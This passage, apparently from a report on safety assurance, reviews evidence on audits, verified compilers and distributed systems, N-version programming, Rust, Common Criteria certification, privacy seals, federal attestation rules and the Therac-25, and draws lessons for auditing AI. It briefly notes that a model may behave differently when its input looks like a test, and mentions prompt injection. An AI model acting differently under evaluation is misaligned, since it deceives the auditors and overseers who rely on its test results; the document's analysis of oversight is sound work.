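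*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different arrangement, run with the board. The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least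 accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect checks. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% at between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

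Auditors also overstated the pollution of some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was easier than taking and documenting a proper sample. Auditors therefore probably filed false reports to save effort as well as to please the client.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the drop in false reports.

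This fits the previous section's condition for honest reporting. Under the old rules, auditors could lose their certificates, but hardly anyone checked their readings. Even with only a 20% chance of a check on each visit, an auditor who invents the results of ten visits has about an 11% chance of escaping every check.

### What the Gujarat experiment leaves open

Every plant in the treatment group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to do little alone. An auditor can take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checks it. Even if somebody occasionally repeats a measurement, auditors who aren't randomly assigned can still attract clients by being known as lenient.

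When auditors of the plants in the treatment group began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) relative to the other plants. But this pay began for all the treatment group's plants at once, at the start of the second year, so something else that changed then could have contributed to the rise.

The plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the control plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely high readings at control plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, since they came from plants with long records of violations. The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the estimate for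 air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Better audits reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest report was more likely to bring them a severe penalty. Closure notices and orders to cut off the electricity made up less than 10% of the board's actions on readings less than 1.5 times the limit, but more than 70% on readings more than ten times the limit.

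The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who check the auditors might start colluding with them. In any given year, about 30% of the plants filed no audit, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file. By a very rough estimate, the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. The board adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements in a revised scheme in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that supported the study.

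### Bugs in ordinary compilers

Incentives matter less when the design secures the property, but a design can fall short of what its makers claim. Compilers are a good example. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into processor instructions. If the translation is wrong, the finished program may misbehave even though the source code is correct, and an auditor who reads only the source code will find nothing wrong.

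In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random programs in the language C. The main obstacle was knowing the correct output, so they translated each program with several compilers, ran the translated versions and compared their outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake, and a majority vote usually showed which. This only works if each program has a single correct output, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose effect the C standard leaves undefined.

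In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255. GCC's developers put 25 of the reported bugs in their most urgent category, for bugs that hold up a release.

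These compilers had already been through large test suites. GCC's own suite ran 75.1% of the lines in the compiler, and adding 10,000 random programs raised this only to 75.6%. Most of the new bugs were therefore probably in code that the usual tests had already run, but were exposed by unusual combinations of language features. An assessor's report that the tests ran three quarters of the code therefore gives little information about the bugs in that code.

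### A compiler with a proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked mathematical proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code prescribes. A compiler's front end converts source code into an internal form, its middle end makes that form more efficient, and its back end produces the processor's instructions. In 2011, the proof did not cover part of CompCert's front end.

Yang and colleagues found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code. In one, the compiler mishandled the sign in a comparison with −1 and got the result wrong. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, partly in response to these reports.

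Another problem came from the proof's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction. CompCert could therefore produce that instruction with a number that was too large. The next tool in the chain rejected the result, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would, so no faulty program ran. The proof was correct for the processor as described, which accepted larger numbers in this instruction than the real one does.

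Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's middle end. By comparison, the middle end contained at least 49 of the 79 bugs they found in GCC and at least 75 of the 202 they found in LLVM. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could not find any wrong-code bugs.

The totals are not a fair comparison, because GCC and LLVM are much larger and received most of the testing effort. The absence of a whole class of bugs is better evidence, but Csmith never generated programs with floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion, so the clean results don't cover those features. Six years of clean tests alone would support only a claim about programs like the ones Csmith writes. The proof applies to every program in the part of C that it covers, and the tests give some reason to think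 that the proof's assumptions match reality.

However, CompCert lacked some useful features of C, and adding one means extending the proof, which few compiler developers have the skills to do. Yang and colleagues found it hard to imagine a proved compiler for the newer C++ standard, because the draft was so complex.

### Three distributed systems and their surroundings

A distributed system, in which several servers keep copies of the same data, has a harder environment than a compiler, which runs on one machine and deals mostly with files. The servers must agree on the data even if one crashes or the network loses a message. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the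 code, disrupted the network and the file system, and checked for bugs known from other distributed systems.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the systems with proofs, but none were in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. This is impressive because protocols are notoriously hard to implement. When they reviewed the known bugs of mature systems without proofs, they found many protocol errors.

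Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the "shim layer", a small amount of unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. If a message arrived twice, an old value could overwrite a newer one. Someone could also hide a command in the name of a data item, and Verdi would carry it out. This bug is much like the prompt injection described earlier, although Verdi contains no AI.

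Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could make it carry out a request twice. If the request were a payment, the customer would pay twice even though the program met its specification.

The remaining three were in the tools that check the proofs. Two of them could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program, for example when the wrong version of a software library was used. The developer would then see a report that the proof had succeeded and have no reason to doubt it. Such a report amounts to a false certificate, even though nobody has a reason to lie.

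Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues did not examine the operating system, the core of the proof checker or the hardware, any of which could contain more bugs. Still, the bugs they found were concentrated at the boundary between proved and unproved parts, where the code and specifications typically came to a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. A testing toolkit they built for this boundary found 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

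The studies of CompCert and the distributed systems suggest that assessors estimating B, the previous section's probability that a simple safety channel has a flaw, should spend most of their time on the specification and on whatever connects the channel to the rest of the world. The studies do not give a value for B, since they counted bugs in a few large programs.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

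Someone who can't prove a program correct may instead run several imperfect ones and take a majority vote on their outputs, a method called N-version programming. By the 1980s engineers were already using pairs of programs in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. The method protects against mistakes only if the programs contain different ones.

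Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. To be accepted, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

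Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But Knight and Leveson found that several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. On some inputs, eight programs failed.

That would be very unlikely if the versions failed independently. Even if each had failed on one input in a hundred, which is worse than any of them did, the chance that a million inputs would include one on which eight or more versions failed would be about 1 in 5,000. In a passage that Ganssle quotes on his blog about embedded software, Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level", at least for this program.

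The students could make the same mistakes without copying from each other. Knight and Leveson had suspected beforehand that people make similar mistakes on difficult problems, such as mishandling values at the edge of a permitted range. When they asked the students which parts they found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Shared difficulty also caused the joint failures in the previous section's reactor example.

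Twenty-one of the students estimated how reliable their own programs were, and eleven said 95% or less, although every program did better than 99%. Even a developer with nothing to sell can therefore make an honest, modest statement that is a poor guide to what the program does.

### Do separate programs always fail together?

Most of the students had only a few months' experience with computers, and all of them worked on the same geometry problem from the same requirements. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and former students of his argued that a better development process could keep failures independent, and that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied that such conjectures needed evidence.

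The compiler study seems at first to support Avizienis. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for one of their test programs, and they say that this differs from what Knight and Leveson found. They suspect the reason is that the compilers' internal forms, where most of the bugs occur, differ greatly from one compiler to another.

But the two studies counted different things. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two versions were wrong on the same input, and a version was wrong if any of 241 intermediate and final results was off. Two versions could therefore fail together with different wrong results. Yang and colleagues looked for identical wrong outputs, and their test programs printed a number with many possible wrong values. If two compilers both mistranslate a program, the printed numbers will rarely match unless the compilers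 made the same mistake. The decision to launch an interceptor or not has only one wrong answer, so programs that get it wrong always agree. Voting is therefore more dangerous for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an e-mail contains a customer record, than for calculations with many possible results.

Cost has been the other main objection to N-version programming. Regehr, who co-wrote the compiler study, has pointed out that dozens of C compilers already exist. Language models may remove the objection for other programs. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun to experiment with generating many versions of a program from one specification, now that each version costs so little. However, if one model writes all the versions, they share its training and probably its misunderstandings. There is little reason to expect them to fail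 more independently than the students' versions did, since the students had at least learned to program in different places.

### How far the results apply to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more accurately when their incentives changed. In the software studies, the proofs held wherever the specification was right and the assumptions were true, and nearly all the problems arose elsewhere. Both findings apply only partly to AI.

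AI developers also tend to choose and pay their auditors, as a later section describes, and those auditors have as much room for convenient judgements as the auditors in Gujarat had. Plant operators in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters or run the boiler more gently for the day, much as a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Unannounced checks are a sensible response in both cases, but it's harder to hide a test from a language model, because the model reads every word of it.

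A pollution reading is much easier to check than a safety finding. The law sets a limit in milligrams per cubic metre, both parties use the same standard procedure, and a second visit ten days later should give roughly the same number. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether an AI model is safe enough to release because they ran different tests or set different thresholds. Paying auditors for agreement with a second auditor could simply teach them to run the same tests. The Gujarat scheme would work best for narrow claims that somebody else can measure again, such as how often a given model version leaks a record in a specified test.

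More than thirty audit firms worked in Gujarat in each year of the experiment, so they were easy to assign at random, whereas few organisations can assess an advanced AI model, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in getting to know the client, as in financial accounting. They say that reputation may work better in concentrated markets, but that recent American history gives little reason to rely on it without regulatory oversight. The board in Gujarat could also cut off a factory's electricity, and an honest report about an AI model may change little if nobody has a comparable power.

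The compiler study applies only partly to AI models. CompCert's developers could begin a proof because the C standard describes what each program means, but no document describes the correct answer to every customer complaint. Yang and colleagues could compare compilers with each other instead of relying on such a document. Comparing several models is not an equivalent substitute, because two good answers to a complaint can differ completely and several models can make the same mistake.

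The ordinary software around the model is a better match. A program that decides which tools an agent may call, or which addresses it may reach, can have an exact specification and perhaps a proof. The distributed systems suggest that, even with a proof, the company with the customer-records agent should begin by testing the few hundred lines and settings that connect its gateway to everything else. Its engineers could have a flawless proof that the gateway forwards nothing to an outside address, and still lose records through a backup service that does not use the gateway.

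## Security records of certified, self-attested and memory-safe software

The records of real products are harder to interpret than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigns certificates or safer programming languages to products at random. Companies that seek a certificate may already be more careful than those that don't, or attackers may target their customers more often. The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people have looked. Thousands of researchers look for flaws in a popular phone, while a rarely used card reader may contain many more that nobody has reported. Still, these records cover far more products than any experiment could, and some go back more than twenty years.

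### How Rust rules out memory errors

A running program keeps its data in blocks of memory. In C and C++, programmers themselves must make sure that the program never writes past the end of a block (a buffer overflow) and never uses a block after giving it back for reuse (a use-after-free). Either mistake may let an attacker change the program's data or make the program run the attacker's own commands.

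Rust is a memory-safe language whose compiler rejects programs that break its rules on "ownership" and "borrowing". Each piece of data has one owner, which is a variable, and the program frees the memory when the owner disappears, for example at the end of a function. If the programmer passes ownership to another variable, the compiler rejects any later line that uses the old one. Other parts of the program can borrow the data by holding a reference to it. At any one time, either any number of parts may read the data or a single part may change it, and no reference may outlast the owner.

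Suppose a program holds a reference to the first name in a list and then adds another name. If the list no longer fits in its block of memory, the program copies it to a larger block and frees the old one, so the reference points to memory that may soon hold something else. A C++ compiler accepts this program, but Rust's compiler rejects it because it changes the list while a reference to part of it is still in use.

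The compiler for a memory-safe language can't always determine whether a program will read past the end of a list, since the position may depend on what a user types. It therefore adds a check that stops the program if the position is out of range. An attacker may still be able to crash the program by triggering this check, but can't use the out-of-range position to read or change other data.

Some work, such as controlling hardware or calling code written in C, needs operations that the Rust compiler can't check. Programmers put these in blocks marked "unsafe" and are responsible for getting them right. The compiler also doesn't check whether a program serves its purpose, so a Rust program with no memory errors can still e-mail a customer's record to the wrong address.

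### Android's record

Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities that year, for the first time. An earlier Google report put the share at 76% for 2019. Google now adds about as much new Rust code as new C++ code to Android. The share can also fall because people find more flaws of other kinds, so the number of flaws per line of code is more informative.

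Google found one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust in Android. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its historical data for C and C++. The difference is 5,000-fold, but Google claims only a reduction of more than 1,000 times, which is sensible because one flaw is very little to base a rate on. The 95% upper limit for a count of one is about 4.7 flaws, or roughly one per million lines.

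This calculation allows for chance but not for other problems with the comparison. Google collected the data on its own product and has promoted its switch to Rust. People have had much longer to find flaws in the older code than in the Rust code. Google may also have used Rust for different tasks, or the engineers who took it up early may be unusually good. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain the result. If nine out of ten memory flaws in the Rust code are still undiscovered, that code has 2 per million lines, 500 times fewer than the C and C++ code.

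About 4% of Google's Rust code, some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If these lines were as prone to memory errors as C and C++, they would contain about 200 of them, yet Google found only one in all its Rust code. Google says it doesn't know for certain why unsafe Rust has so few. One likely reason is that unsafe blocks are short and, because they are marked, reviewers know where to look.

The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. An attacker could not have exploited it on phones that use Scudo, Android's default software for allocating memory. Scudo surrounds larger blocks of memory with guard pages, which the program may not touch, so a write that runs past the end of such a block crashes the program. The crash also helped Google find the flaw, although the crash reports didn't make clear that an overflow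 was the cause, which slowed the response. Scudo is not mandatory, so phones from a manufacturer that had replaced it might not have had this protection.

At Google, changes to Rust code also spend about 25% less time in review than changes to C++ code, and engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust's guarantee is much narrower than a proof like CompCert's, but ordinary programmers get it whenever they compile a Rust program.

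Google still hires outside testers for software written in Rust. When it made its file-sharing feature Quick Share work with Apple's AirDrop, it used Rust for the part that receives data from other devices, then hired the security company NetSPI to try to break the feature. According to Google, NetSPI found that the feature does not leak any information, which Rust's compiler could not have established.

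### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, databases and operating systems. The vendor writes a "security target", a document that specifies which parts of the product the evaluators will examine, the product's security functions and the operating environment it assumes. Many vendors start from a template for their type of product. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to check the product against the security target, and a national authority issues the certificate.

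The certificate carries an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. A higher level means the evaluators demanded more evidence and examined it more thoroughly, not that the product has more security functions. Evaluators look closely at how the vendor develops the product, assuming that a good process will probably lead to a secure product. The highest levels also require a formal proof about the specification, but not about the program that is supposed to implement it.

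*Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5,394 products had received certificates by November 2023, most of them after evaluations costing hundreds of thousands of euros.

The vendor writes the security target, so it can leave out awkward questions. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) describes a certified network camera whose certification report stated that attackers had no chance of connecting a malicious device to the local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera's network connection, which many buyers would consider the most important part. An earlier level 4 certificate for Windows assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. Both certificates may have been accurate, but a buyer who saw only the level would have learned little about how well the product would resist an attack.

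### Do stricter evaluations go with fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues examined whether products that undergo stricter evaluations are more secure. They collected the public documents for 5,356 certificates and wrote software that matched the certified products with the US government's National Vulnerability Database. When they checked a sample by hand, 89% of the product matches were correct. The software linked 362 certified products to known vulnerabilities, 59% of which became public only after the product was certified.

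The certified products had much the same kinds of weakness as open-source software. The most common was buffer overflow, so certification had evidently not eliminated the type of error that Rust's rules are designed to prevent.

Janovsky and colleagues then looked at nine of the requirements that make up an evaluation, such as how thoroughly the vendor tests the product and how hard the evaluators look for vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation to measure how closely stricter versions of each requirement were associated with fewer or milder vulnerabilities while the certificate was valid. This correlation is 0 if two rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is exactly the reverse of the other.

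| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Statement of security objectives | −0.07 | −0.14 (not significant) |
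| Statement of security requirements | −0.07 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Procedures for fixing flaws | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Overall evaluation level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

Products that met stricter requirements had only slightly fewer known flaws, but the flaws tended to be less severe. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong. That seems overstated, since even a correlation of −0.35 means that one ranking accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the other. The overall certification level, which buyers are most likely to notice, was not reliably related to the number of flaws.

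Configuration management means keeping track of every version of a product and its parts. It may prevent serious flaws, or careful companies may simply be good at both record-keeping and security. Evaluation levels also differ between types of product, and a database has different flaws from a firewall. Every product in the study was certified, so the study can't show whether certification itself makes a product more secure. It also counted flaws in parts of a product outside the security target, although most buyers would want to know about those too.

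Janovsky and colleagues had to leave smartcards out of this analysis because the smartcard industry rarely reports vulnerabilities to the database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, but with so little reporting, that low count is not good evidence that smartcards are secure.

The study also looked at how vendors handle flaws after certification. By filing a maintenance update, a vendor can make minor changes to a product without another full evaluation. One update, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that were public before the product was certified. Another left a vulnerable feature in the product and instructed users to keep it switched off. In several updates, vendors dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the security target and gave their reasons in a document that the public can't see.

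### Two flaws in certified chips

Smartcards undergo some of the most thorough evaluations, and their makers build them from other certified products. A bank card may use a certified chip that runs a certified cryptographic library. Reusing parts saves work but also spreads any flaw the first evaluators missed. *Chain of trust* found that at least 10% of all certified products rely on just a dozen components.

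In 2017 researchers disclosed that a library from the German chip maker Infineon generated weak keys for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and its security depends on nobody being able to work out what they are. Infineon's library used a shortcut and generated every prime with the same formula:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes, so only k and a vary from key to key. This leaves far fewer possible primes than a random choice would, and an attacker can use the pattern to calculate the secret primes from the public key. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, who discovered the flaw and named it ROCA in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), estimated that breaking a key of the common 2,048-bit length would take at most about $40,000 of rented computing. (Two of them later worked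 on the *sec-certs* study.)

The exact number of evaluations that missed ROCA is unclear. Janovsky and colleagues' software links 16 certificates directly to the flaw, and a text search for the faulty library's version number finds 32. Another 119 certificates refer to one of the 16, but some of those products may not use the library, and their evaluators may have accepted the earlier result without re-examining it. Evaluators could in principle have found the flaw by generating many keys and looking for patterns, since a weak key can be recognised from its public part alone.

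Certificates were also of limited help in identifying who was affected. In June 2017, EU governments received a memo that named two vulnerable products and a company that had built them, but not Infineon. Estonia's national identity card used a different certified chip with the same library. Following the references between certificates from the two named products would not have led to the Estonian card. The Estonian government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use the cards to vote online.

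EUCLEAK, another flaw in an Infineon library, became public in September 2024. It is a side channel, meaning that a device unintentionally reveals a secret through something like its power use, timing or radiation. To sign a message, the chip chooses a secret random number and computes its inverse. The time this took depended on the number. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab measured the chip's electromagnetic radiation, worked out the secret numbers and recovered the private key from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. An attacker must physically obtain the device, open it and use equipment costing about $11,000, so EUCLEAK is much less dangerous to most users than ROCA.

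Roche found that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. If each evaluation had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be less than 2%. Either each evaluation's chance was lower than 5% or, more likely, the evaluations were not independent. Evaluators can reuse each other's results, and laboratories that follow the same guidance probably look for the same things. The students who wrote 27 versions of one program did not share results, yet their programs often failed on the same inputs.

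One flaw missed by eighty evaluations is little evidence of how many others they caught. Laboratories may well find serious flaws that vendors fix before certification, but their results are confidential, so only the failures become public. This secrecy makes it hard for a good laboratory to show that it is worth its fee.

### Adverse selection among privacy seals

A certificate with low standards can attract untrustworthy applicants. The company TRUSTe charged websites a fee to display a seal showing that it had approved their privacy policies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first published in 2006, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites that carried the seal with other popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for practices such as sending spam and distributing unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with the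 seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

Edelman explained this as adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts the people it is best to avoid. A well-known, honest shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious site gains more and will apply if the certifier does little checking. The seal was meant to help buyers recognise good sellers, which they could not do in Akerlof's used-car market, but it was so easy to get that bad sellers bought it too.

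Sites with the TRUSTe seal may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to honesty. For example, a site that collects e-mail addresses has more use for a privacy seal and also more opportunity to send spam. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only, and sites with the seal still did worse. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so the problem seems to be TRUSTe's low standards rather than seals in general. A visitor who relied on the TRUSTe seal would have been misled on average, but the study does not show that the seal made any site worse.

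In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised annual checks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

### The federal software form

The US government tried self-attestation on a large scale. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update of network software made by SolarWinds, and many federal agencies installed it. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the government's later demand for written assurances to this attack. In September 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. It barred agencies from using software covered by the new rules unless the producer attested to following secure development practices set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

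The vendor attested that it followed certain development practices, such as recording where code came from and monitoring who had access to the systems that built the software. It did not attest that the software was free of flaws. An agency could accept an assessment by an approved outside assessor in place of the attestation, and could require one for critical software. A vendor that did not follow every practice could submit a plan to adopt the missing ones.

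OMB's *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023) exempted free software such as web browsers, because agencies cannot negotiate with its producer. It also postponed the deadlines until OMB had approved a common form. OMB and the cybersecurity agency CISA released the form in March 2024, so agencies had to collect attestations for critical software by about June and for the rest by about September. The vendor's chief executive or an authorised employee had to sign the form, according to *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*.

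In a January 2025 executive order, President Biden acknowledged that some vendors under this system commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities in their software" (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, vendors would submit supporting evidence with their attestations, and CISA would check a sample. The government would publish the results with the vendors' names and could refer failed attestations to the Attorney General. These checks would have served much the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

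President Trump cancelled the planned checks in June 2025, before they had begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* pointed out that this left the original form of self-attestation in place and arguably put vendors under less pressure. On 23 January 2026, OMB also abolished the government-wide requirement in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still use the self-attestation form.

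OMB called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security, kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs, and ignored insecure hardware. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) had already used the phrase "unproven and burdensome" in June, less than a year after agencies had to start collecting forms from all covered vendors.

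SAFECode, an industry group for software security, disagreed. It did not find the form especially burdensome, because any vendor with a mature security programme would already follow the practices and only had to say so. One form was valid for the whole government, and agencies got a common baseline without using scarce expertise to write their own rules. SAFECode worried that vendors would now have to prepare a different package for each agency. Its main criticism was that the form covered only part of NIST's framework.

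OMB was right that the form was unproven, in the sense that there was little evidence of whether it had made federal software safer. Such evidence would have been hard to get because nearly all vendors with federal customers had to attest, which left no good comparison group. The sample checks could at least have shown how many attestations were true, but the administration cancelled those too. SAFECode's argument about the burden is persuasive for large vendors but less so for small ones that had never documented their practices. The form's low cost also has a drawback, since an attestation that takes little effort provides less assurance. A knowingly false statement to the federal government can be a crime, but this deters few vendors if nobody checks.

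### Outside assessment of defence contractors

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, planned to move its contractors from self-assessment to certification. For years they had only promised to protect sensitive information. In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a small group of them and found that they did not consistently apply required controls, such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login. The sample was too small to reliably estimate compliance across the industry, but the findings gave the department a reason to stop relying on promises alone.

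The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the US Department of Defense introduced in 2020 and later simplified, has three levels. Level 1 requires basic safeguards. Level 2 is for contractors that handle more sensitive material, such as technical drawings, and requires 110 security controls from a NIST standard. Level 3 adds protection against advanced attackers. Level 2 contractors must meet the same controls whether they assess themselves or are assessed by an outsider, so comparing the two sets of results could show how much contractors overstate their compliance.

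Phase 1, from November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have brought outside assessments into many more contracts from 10 November 2026, but there was a clear shortage of assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 organisations were authorised to assess them in December 2025, according to a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress (reported in Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). That is about 870 contractors per organisation. Since a certificate lasts three years, each organisation would have to complete nearly 300 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. With so few assessors, contractors also could not easily choose a rigorous one over a lenient one.

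On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and began a 60-day review. It cited compliance costs and bureaucracy, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. During the suspension, officials may ask for self-assessments in new contracts but may not require outside assessments, and they must remove that requirement from existing contracts, according to the National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*. Contractors must still protect the information. The department still carries out some assessments itself, and the Justice Department can sue contractors that make false claims about their security. A contractor that expects a department assessment has more reason to report honestly than a software vendor had when it signed the federal form.

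The suspension was still in force on 31 August 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026). MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey by the security company Redspin in which most respondents already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one despite the suspension. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and contractors interested in certification were probably more likely to respond.

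## Accidents and disputes in which a safety claim was relied on

Accident investigations and lawsuits sometimes show how a particular buyer came to trust a particular claim, because they make letters, test results and meeting notes public. Counts of known flaws rarely show this. In each of the four cases below, someone relied on a safety claim that was false or went further than the evidence. For each case, the reader can ask who made the claim, what it was based on, who could have checked it and what design would have made it unnecessary.

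### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it massively overdosed six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays, and a turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. For electrons, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the machine fired about 100 times as much current at a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the output. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in the wrong position, a concentrated beam could hit the patient.

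An older model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, partly by adapting programs from earlier machines.

In a 1983 safety analysis, AECL assumed that extensive testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been used for 2,700 hours. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about one in 900 hours.

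After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. It improved the switch arrangement and told hospitals that the new version was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000.

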